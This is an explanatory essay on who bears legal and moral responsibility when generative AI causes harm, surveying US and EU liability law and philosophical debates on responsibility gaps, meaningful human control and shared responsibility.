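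In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and released it with inadequate safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. In its answer to the parents' suit the same month, OpenAI denied having caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had urged the boy more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid users to get around safety measures.

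Courts may find that design had little to do with these deaths, since a suicide usually has many causes. But the appeal to the terms of use seems weak as a moral argument. Riehl was a journalist with a link he could check, whereas a teenager in distress is among the people least able to act on a warning. Developers can also foresee such users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could not have known which of them would come to harm, but it knew that many were at risk.

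### Blaming the AI under California law

Some statutes already settle part of the dispute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements would presumably fail in California.

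The law covers the consultant and every company in the chain. Cooper and colleagues describe both computers and humans as scapegoats. The law stops defendants from blaming the computer, but they can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and they can present evidence that someone else was at fault. A developer can therefore still blame the consultant for not checking.

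### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly assigns tasks in advance. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. In the running case, the developer is therefore the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the tool.

The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers must have these systems assessed before selling them, keep any logs under their control, and correct faults. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The European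 Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform workers before using such a system on them. The duties are divided by what each party can control, since the provider can test the system and the deployer can decide who oversees it and how much time they get.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
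|---|---|---|
| Explain a general-purpose model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | Developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and disclose some AI-made content | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules in areas such as hiring and public benefits | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
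| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules would probably not help the claimant even in 2028, because the consultant's tool drafts a report about policy and does not assess anyone's eligibility. The rules would apply if the department used a similar tool to decide individual claims.

The transparency rules are more relevant to the running case, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Omnibus left them in place. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A consulting firm could therefore publish an AI-written report without a label because a manager had signed it, even though a hurried signature does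 little to protect readers.

The Omnibus also deals with companies that turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a writing assistant to screen benefit claims. Such a company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical help. The original provider has neither duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

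### Compensation under the EU's product liability rules

The AI Act does not give people a general right to compensation. A separate European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people injured by defective products claim compensation, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

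Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect unless the company can prove otherwise. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This presumption could matter more than any other rule to someone facing a developer that holds all the test results.

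Several of the directive's provisions follow the control and knowledge conditions. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time. It cannot use the defence that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update within its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A component's maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. The developer could therefore blame the vendor's design in the earlier example, where the vendor's instruction to cite a source for every claim led the model to invent references.

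But no company in the chain can reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming a third party. If a defective model and a careless user together injure a bystander, the model's developer may have to pay in full and then try to recover part of the money from others. The developer also cannot use its terms of service as a defense against the injured person's claim.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. The claimant in the running case lost money, so they cannot recover it under the directive.

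It is also unclear how far the directive covers false statements. Under its preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same is true of a chatbot's bad advice, but this is unconvincing because a chatbot's words come from the way the developer built it, while a newspaper only carries words that a person wrote.

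The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped the claimant more. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law, which can cover financial losses in some countries. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, courts would often have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

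### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes furthest in dividing responsibility between developers and deployers. It replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect, as ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) explains, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In lawsuits for unlawful discrimination, Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame for the violation. The section covers cases in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone, such as whether they got a job, a loan or a home.

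Suppose a landlord uses a tool to rank applicants for a flat, and it ranks members of one ethnic group lower. A court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault, perhaps because it never tested for this. The developer then owes $60,000 and the landlord $40,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only the landlord's share, since the section does not itself make each company liable for the whole sum. An injured person under the EU directive would not have this problem. Colorado's approach matches payment to fault more closely, but the victim bears more of the risk that a company cannot pay.

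A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. If the landlord had bought software for sorting marketing contacts and used it to rank tenants, the developer would owe nothing under this section. The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory acts, so a developer can no longer use its contract to shift its own share of that liability to a customer. An exception protects developers whose customers used a tool outside those intended or agreed uses.

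After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to tell the person affected what part the system played. On request, the deployer must also identify the system and its developer, if it has that information. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

The law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and its usage policy forbids such use. It also exempts tools that an individual uses only to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative work. A small firm's tool for summarising job applications might qualify, even if slightly less favourable summaries kept some applicants from getting an interview. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but the applicants would have no right under this statute to learn that the firm had used AI.

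Both Colorado's law and the Omnibus let a developer avoid duties by stating what its product is not for. This is fair if the company enforces the restriction, for example by closing the accounts of customers who ignore it. It is much less fair if the company can see that thousands of customers use its chatbot to screen job applicants and does nothing, because it can then foresee the use as well as the error.

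### Legal duties and moral blame

These laws are poor evidence of who deserves blame. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for hiring and public benefits by 16 months, mainly because technical standards were late and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. The delay does not make a developer that tests a hiring tool carelessly any less blameworthy. The product liability directive covers a broken arm but not the loss of public benefits, though losing benefits may harm a person more. Liability without proof of fault also means, by design, that a blameless company may have to pay. Walters's defeat does not show that OpenAI had done all it should.

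The laws give some support to the idea that responsibility should follow control and knowledge. Lawmakers in Brussels and Denver both tied a developer's liability to uses it could foresee or had intended, and neither let a deployer off merely because someone else had built the system. They agreed on this despite disagreeing about much else, including whether one company should have to pay another's share. But they may have chosen those limits because industry lobbied for them, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the limits are morally right.

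A law can also change what people are to blame for by giving them a duty they did not clearly have before. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to explain the model's limits to companies that build on it. If the developer in the running case knew that its model invents references when instructed to support every claim, and did not tell the vendor, it broke a duty it knew it had. If it did tell the vendor, and the vendor kept that instruction anyway, most of the blame for that part of the failure belongs to the vendor.

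## Whether some harms leave no one responsible

The arguments for blaming the user, the deployer or the developer all depend on somebody having failed to take reasonable care. The consultant skipped a check, the firm set an impossible deadline, or the developer left out an inexpensive safeguard. But an AI tool might cause harm even when everyone involved has taken reasonable care, and since the tool cannot bear blame, there may then be nobody to blame.

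### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced this problem to philosophy. He argued that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control of it to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement because no manual can list what they will do after learning.

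One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower. Its software learns by trial and error how to shorten waiting times, and one day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and could not have predicted it. It also could not have removed such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

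With one unstated step added, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it learns in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can control or predict it well enough.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

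Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, but he opposed using them because he thought a war could be just only if someone could be held responsible for the deaths in it. To kill when no one can be held responsible, he wrote, is to "treat our enemy like vermin" (quoted in Königs, 2022, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*).

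### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four problems. They blame the problems on trade secrecy, outsourcing and professional culture as well as machine learning. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone has a good excuse, so nobody is to blame for a harm | A school secretary uses a chatbot to translate a letter about a £200 grant. She and the chatbot's developer both take care, but an ambiguous phrase leads one family to apply a week late, when the money has gone |
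| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own conduct to others | A team leader gives an employee an AI-written appraisal saying he "lacks initiative". He asks what she means, and she doesn't know |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain a decision to the public | A council's AI tool summarises residents' objections to a building project and leaves out flooding. The planning officer can't say why, and the vendor won't |
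| Active responsibility | People who should prevent harm don't see this as their job, or lack the skill or motivation | The makers of a homework app measure how much time it saves, and nobody checks what it tells children about medicines |

Only the culpability gap matches Matthias's argument. In the other three examples, somebody fails in a duty. The team leader, for instance, is to blame for handing over an appraisal she could not defend. These failures still matter, partly because people who expect to have to explain themselves tend to take more care.

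Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced culpability gaps long before AI. They worry that people with a good excuse have less reason to prevent harm, that victims may go without compensation, and that angry people may look for a scapegoat.

### Foreseeing errors without foreseeing the error

The premise about control and prediction only partly fits generative AI. Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning after they are sold. A typical language model finishes training before release, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. Some products store memories of earlier conversations, and developers often replace one model with another, but the developer decides whether to make that replacement.

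Matthias also observed that people cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. This is still largely true of language models, and no set of tests could include every letter a school might want to translate. The developer in the school example could not have known that this phrase would mislead this family.

It could have known that some phrases would mislead some families. Matthias dismissed this reply in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But it can be enough to foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident, as in the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp. Matthias reached his conclusion partly by requiring people to know "the particular facts", whereas most philosophers also count what a person should have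 known. In another footnote, he accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

But the reply does not show that somebody is always to blame. An oyster bar knows that one of its oysters will eventually make a customer ill, but if it uses a good supplier, keeps the oysters cold and warns pregnant customers, the illness may be nobody's fault. Blame depends on whether anyone neglected a precaution that this kind of error called for.

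The amount of control also varies. Matthias's lift moves by itself, whereas the consultant's AI tool only wrote a draft, and the consultant and the manager decided whether to send it. His argument works best when nobody can supervise the machine because it is too fast or has information that its operator lacks. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. Similarly, the school secretary uses the chatbot because she can't read the language. The consulting firm has no such excuse, because it could check every citation or write the report without AI if it were willing to pay for the time.

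### Software that acts in someone's name

Generative AI can also speak for its user. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) discusses the resulting "proxy gap", an idea from earlier research. The system represents a person but acts partly on its own, so the person does not fully understand how it produces its messages or fully control them.

Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant handle her routine email while she is on holiday. A builder offers to start work on her loft on Monday for £2,000, and the assistant accepts in her name. The builder turns down another job. The woman has never seen the message, and the builder doesn't know that software wrote it.

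If she allowed the assistant to accept offers, she took the risk. If the vendor told her that the assistant would only draft replies, the vendor is to blame. The case is harder if she gave clear instructions, the vendor tested the product well, and the assistant accepted the offer anyway. A human assistant who did this would be at fault, but when software takes that person's place, no one bears their share of the blame.

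The builder could still turn to the woman. She chose to let software speak for her, so she owes him an explanation and probably some money, even if she did nothing wrong. The proxy gap is therefore more a lack of someone to blame than a lack of someone who should put things right.

### Who judged the framing?

A person can also approve an AI system's output without thinking about the assumptions behind it. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) gives the example of a recruiter whose firm uses AI to rank job applicants. The firm trained the system on its old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can overrule any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off each decision. But she has never asked what "high performer" means or whether the old records are a fair guide to merit.

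Walton calls this an answerability gap. The firm can trace the decision to the recruiter, but she did not exercise the judgement that would justify holding her responsible, so blaming her would make her a scapegoat. Walton also expects better systems to worsen the problem, because people can reasonably stop checking a system with a good track record.

In this example, though, someone at the firm or its vendor chose the label and the data, and that person can answer for those choices. With generative AI there may be no such person. Suppose the consultant asks the AI tool whether a welfare service is "worth keeping", and the draft measures worth by cost per claimant. Every figure is correct. The consultant could rewrite any sentence but never considers whether cost is the right measure, and nobody at the vendor or the developer chose that measure for this report.

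Even so, deciding what to measure is a large part of what the department pays the consultant to do. A questionable measure is harder to notice than a false citation, so the consultant may deserve less blame for it, but they have still neglected a duty. Walton describes the gap as "a missing act, not a missing participant", which makes it a different problem from the one Matthias described.

### Doubts about the gap

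Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides writers who reply to Matthias into those who doubt such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who treat them as a serious problem.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame, so there is still no gap.

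Tigard seems right that being harmed does not entitle people to have someone to blame. If nobody did anything wrong, the family that missed the grant has no more reason to blame anyone than if a storm had delayed the post. But people may still want a culprit, and the school might discipline the secretary to satisfy them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) similarly argues that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in the technology. Even if that is true, the secretary could still be disciplined despite having done nothing wrong.

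Königs argues that a machine's autonomy excuses neither carelessness nor malice, so a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone took due care. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control it or predict precisely what it would do, but she is clearly to blame because she was careless.

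Königs thinks this also removes the main reason to worry about gaps. People still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation if they are careless, so they still have reasons to be careful. He challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with an ordinary machine.

The school letter does not quite meet that challenge, but it shows how using AI can remove fault. Suppose the secretary was careful. She chose a well-tested chatbot and checked the letter by translating it back into English with a different tool, which showed nothing wrong. A professional translator who used the same phrase would have been at fault, because translators are supposed to know which phrases are ambiguous. Königs distrusts such comparisons because a human might also have made the mistake blamelessly. The warning is fair, but this comparison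 is specific enough to be useful.

His argument about incentives also overlooks that a duty of care affects how carefully people do something, but not how often they do it. Now that translation is nearly free, the school might send fifty translated letters a year instead of five. It could take the same care over each one and still mislead ten times as many families. Königs also sets aside harms with many contributors, which include most harms from commercial AI products.

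It can also be unclear what due care requires. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare failures of autonomous systems to the collapse of a bridge, for which nobody is to blame if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bridges have established standards of care, while people still disagree about whether AI can have comparable ones. This remains a problem five years later, and late technical standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

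### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He starts with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. According to Kiener, the driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

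Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise, and the driver can likewise answer for the death even though he cannot undo it.

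Many people who develop or use an AI system will meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both are answerable for it, and neither can use the other's contribution as a reason not to explain their own.

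Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because there are too many answerable people to question them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to volunteer, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby recommend something similar for medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, although they think the responsibility gaps there are real. They want the people involved to take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault.

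The dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests. Asking someone for an explanation does not punish them, so the family in the school example can fairly start with the school and let the school question the vendor. Kiener himself allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the most responsibility first.

A harder objection is that answerability does not replace blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for harms, his critics would have to show why anyone also needed blame, and that blame is still possible if the answers reveal a fault. This is convincing for the school letter, where an explanation, an apology and £200 would leave the family with little to complain about. But the £200 is compensation, which answerability does not guarantee, and the claimant in the running case needs money more than an explanation. Answers could also become a formality, since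 a company that owes thousands of people an explanation may well have a chatbot write them.

### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher thinks people should sometimes accept a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and something morally important is lost whatever the person decides. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice.

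People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Leaving it to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users from seeing disturbing material but may suffer from seeing it. A machine does not suffer, so Danaher argues that leaving a tragic choice to one causes less suffering. People gain this advantage only if they do not then look for a human to blame.

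The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a choice remain fully responsible for it, so hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher accepts that the managers are responsible for the decision to delegate. But he argues that this decision can be entirely justified even if the result is painful, and he doubts that anyone should bear full responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice.

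Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, which excludes nearly all everyday uses of generative AI. The consultant faced no tragic choice about the false citation, because there was no moral reason to leave it in. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the habit of moral judgement.

A better example would be a charity that can help only 40 of 60 families in need and asks a chatbot to choose. But the chatbot might choose differently if it received the applications in a different order, so it would fail Danaher's test of reliability. A lottery would also spare the staff the choice, and they could explain it to the families. Danaher argues that a lottery isn't always enough, because people sometimes want a decision based on reasons. But in that case, the families who were turned down would want to hear the reasons,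 and the staff might be unable to give any.

### Gaps in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is that a machine may be riskier than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap.

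Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. The email assistant, for example, could commit its owner to £2,000 of building work but had no reliable way to tell which promises needed her approval. This gap existed from the moment she switched it on, and would have existed even if the builder had never written.

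The idea is useful because people can look for a control gap before anyone is harmed. The vendor could close this one by making the assistant ask before it agrees to spend money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also propose a design solution, which they call meaningful human control. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, such as how many misleading letters in a thousand a school may send. And once a family has missed a grant, improving the design for next year does not settle who should be held responsible for this year's letter.

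### Which everyday cases are real gaps

The false citation in the running case does not leave a responsibility gap, because the consultant could have looked it up, the firm could have allowed time for that, and the vendor could have labelled it as unchecked. The claimant may never learn which of them was at fault, but that is because other people hold the records. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is a similar case, since a company that lets it answer customers should know the risk. When an AI tool describes job applicants with foreign names less warmly, the owner of a small firm that uses it may be blameless, but the vendor could have tested for the bias.

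Matthias later emphasised power. According to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". In those cases someone is responsible but avoids being held accountable, so they are not gaps in his original sense.

There is a real gap in responsibility only if everyone who built, sold and used the system took reasonable care, and the system still did something for which a human in its place would have been at fault. The school letter qualifies if the secretary and the companies were as careful as described. So does the loft conversion if the vendor had tested the assistant well and the woman's instructions were clear. In both cases, nobody is to blame for a mistake that would once have been the fault of a human translator or assistant.

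Some of these gaps should be temporary. Nobody may be to blame the first time an ambiguous phrase misleads a family. But if the family complains, the school passes the complaint on, and the vendor records it, both the school and the vendor know about the phrase and would be at fault if it misled another family. If they don't bother to pass on or record the complaint, that failure is itself a reason to blame them.

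Real gaps will also usually involve fairly small harms, because reasonable care requires more as the stakes rise. A school can reasonably use a chatbot for a letter about a £200 grant. A hospital would be careless to rely on the same chatbot to explain a planned operation to a patient, because it would have time to find an interpreter.

The exceptions are emergencies in which there is no better option. A paramedic at a roadside at three in the morning may have only a translation app to ask an injured driver about allergies. If the app mistranslates the answer and the driver dies from a reaction to a drug, the paramedic, the ambulance service and the app's developer may all have done everything they reasonably could, though they would still owe the driver's family an explanation.

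## The case for shared and forward-looking responsibility

The family of the driver who died after a translation app garbled his answer would want to know what happened, and the ambulance service would want to prevent a repeat. Neither aim depends on finding a culprit. Several philosophers therefore start by asking who should prevent such harms and who should put things right when prevention fails. They usually divide these tasks among several people, many of whom have done nothing wrong.

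Someone who takes this approach can still blame the consultant for leaving in the false citation. But blaming the consultant doesn't restore the claimant's money, and dismissing the consultant would leave the next one with the same tool and deadline.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that humans should keep such control over decisions to kill, but nobody had explained in detail what it involved. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered an explanation that they hoped would also work for other machines, such as self-driving cars. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's account, but counted machines as part of the process that has to respond to reasons. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the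 process but does not control it in this sense.

Their account has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the **tracking** condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. In one of their examples, software seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Finding such failures requires asking what the system would do in different circumstances.

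For the consultant's writing tool, the test could go like this:

1. **List the reasons that matter.** The report should be accurate, and people could lose money if it is not.
2. **Change the facts.** If the study existed, the tool might cite it. If the study did not exist, the tool might cite it anyway, because it responds to how plausible a reference looks. It therefore fails in the same way as the wolf detector.
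3. **Change the reasons.** Suppose the consultant tells the tool that the report will affect people's benefits, so it must leave out anything unconfirmed. The tool should now remove doubtful claims. If it only adds a cautious sentence to the introduction, it fails again.
4. **Change the tool or its surroundings.** The vendor could add a look-up. Alternatively, the firm could let the tool cite only studies that its staff have already read, much as a city could give self-driving cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

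Someone then has to repeat the test for other errors, since a tool that cites only real studies can still misreport what they found.

**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets both requirements, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

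The running case could easily have the same problem. The vendor's engineers know the tool invents references, but they think checking is the customer's job. The manager knows they are answerable for what they sign, but believes the tool looks everything up. Either the manager has to learn what the tool does, or someone who already knows has to accept some responsibility for the reports.

Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight that the cockpit will let them do whatever they may have to do. Designers must make that check possible. If the pilot checks properly and the plane still fails, responsibility may lie with a designer or mechanic. Similarly, the consultant should ask at the start whether one day is enough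 to check what this tool produces, and the vendor should make the answer easy to find.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, worries more about people who do not see the results of AI as their own than about cases with nobody to blame. Relying on software can create a "moral buffer" between people and what they do. If that is right, teaching the manager how the tool works is not enough, because the manager must also see its results as their own.

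The main weakness of this account is that it does not specify whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. A consulting firm that wanted quick reports and did not care about accuracy could also have full control of its writing tool. The tracing condition is also meant to ensure that somebody can act to prevent harm, but it requires only understanding. A well-informed manager with no say over deadlines would meet it and still be unable to prevent much.

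### Changing the system together

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied harms that no single person could prevent. Her main example was the clothing industry. A shopper who buys a cheap T-shirt has probably not wronged the person who sewed it in any way a court could identify, but the shopper, the retailer and the factory owner all take part in a process that keeps wages low and hours long. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) proposes a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, and they can do so only by acting together. Young kept ordinary blame for identifiable wrongs, such as a factory owner locking the fire exits.

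Not everyone has to do the same amount. Young suggested four things to consider when deciding what someone in a particular position should do.

| Consideration | Question | Who it points to in AI-assisted consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who can most influence the process? | Developers, and governments that buy many reports |
| Privilege | Who gains from it and could afford to change? | Partners in firms that save labour by using AI |
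| Interest | Who has most reason to want change? | Claimants, and consultants who lose work to careless rivals |
| Collective ability | Who is already organised? | Professional bodies, trade unions and welfare rights groups |

These considerations can conflict. Young noted that the most powerful often have an interest in keeping things as they are, so others have to put pressure on them. She also gave the victims of injustice a share of the responsibility, partly because outsiders who act without them may make things worse.

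The shared responsibility model is useful when competition prevents a firm from improving alone. A firm that charges more because it checks every source may lose a contract to a cheaper firm that doesn't. A government department could solve this by requiring every bidder to check its sources, and a welfare rights group could press the department to do so.

The model is much less useful for deciding who should open the cited study, and it could make an ordinary failure look like everyone's problem. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model leads people to play down culpability, such as that of the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the related objection that people have little reason to take a shared task seriously if they can neglect it year after year without becoming blameworthy. Nussbaum seems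 right, as long as each person's share was clear enough for them to know they were neglecting it.

### Answering to the person affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, asks who is responsible for AI and to whom they are responsible. Most discussions focus on the first question. He argues that people who develop AI or use it to make decisions owe an explanation to those the decisions affect. If a judge lengthens a prisoner's sentence on the advice of software and cannot explain that advice, the judge does not fully know what they are doing and also fails the prisoner, who is entitled to ask why.

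Coeckelbergh argues that a human has to give this explanation. Technical methods that make a model easier to understand are valuable mainly because they help people explain their decisions to each other. A good explanation should cover what the listener wants and needs to know, which he recommends finding out by asking the people affected. It does not need to include every cause, because people do not expect that of each other.

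The claimant in the running case probably wants to know whether the department relied on the false study and whether it would have cut the service anyway, and has little interest in how a language model picks its next word. Only the department can answer these questions. To answer honestly, its officials need to know which parts of the report AI wrote and which sources somebody checked. Because the department has a duty to answer the claimant, the firm and the vendor have a duty to keep records and share them.

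Coeckelbergh admits that calling responsibility "distributed" does not show how to distribute it. He mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after interacting with Twitter users. In one analysis, most of the blame went to the designers, developers and those who decided to release it, but Coeckelbergh was not sure why the users should be much less responsible. He explains what the claimant can demand better than he explains which of the people involved owes it.

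Answers also need to come in time. Software that trades shares or intercepts missiles can act before anyone could ask for a reason, and Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation. A department that sends out thousands of AI-written decisions a day has a similar problem if only two employees answer calls about them.

### Owing repair without being to blame

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not pour the gravy, but people would expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

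Goetze explains such cases with the concept of **moral entanglement**, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and that of another person or thing begins. Parents shape how their child behaves, though the child acts independently. Developers similarly shape a system by choosing its training data and deciding when its training is finished, so their intentions continue to affect what it does. If the system causes harm, they should take on some of the duties of someone at fault, such as apologising, explaining, compensating the victim and correcting the system. The people who deploy the system are also entangled with it.

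These duties are stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, so parents usually owe more for their child's behaviour than citizens owe for their country's. This is the least convincing part of the account when applied to work, because it implies that an engineer who takes pride in a model owes more to the people it harms than a colleague who did the same work just for the salary. It would be fairer to base the duty on what each of them contributed and what their job was.

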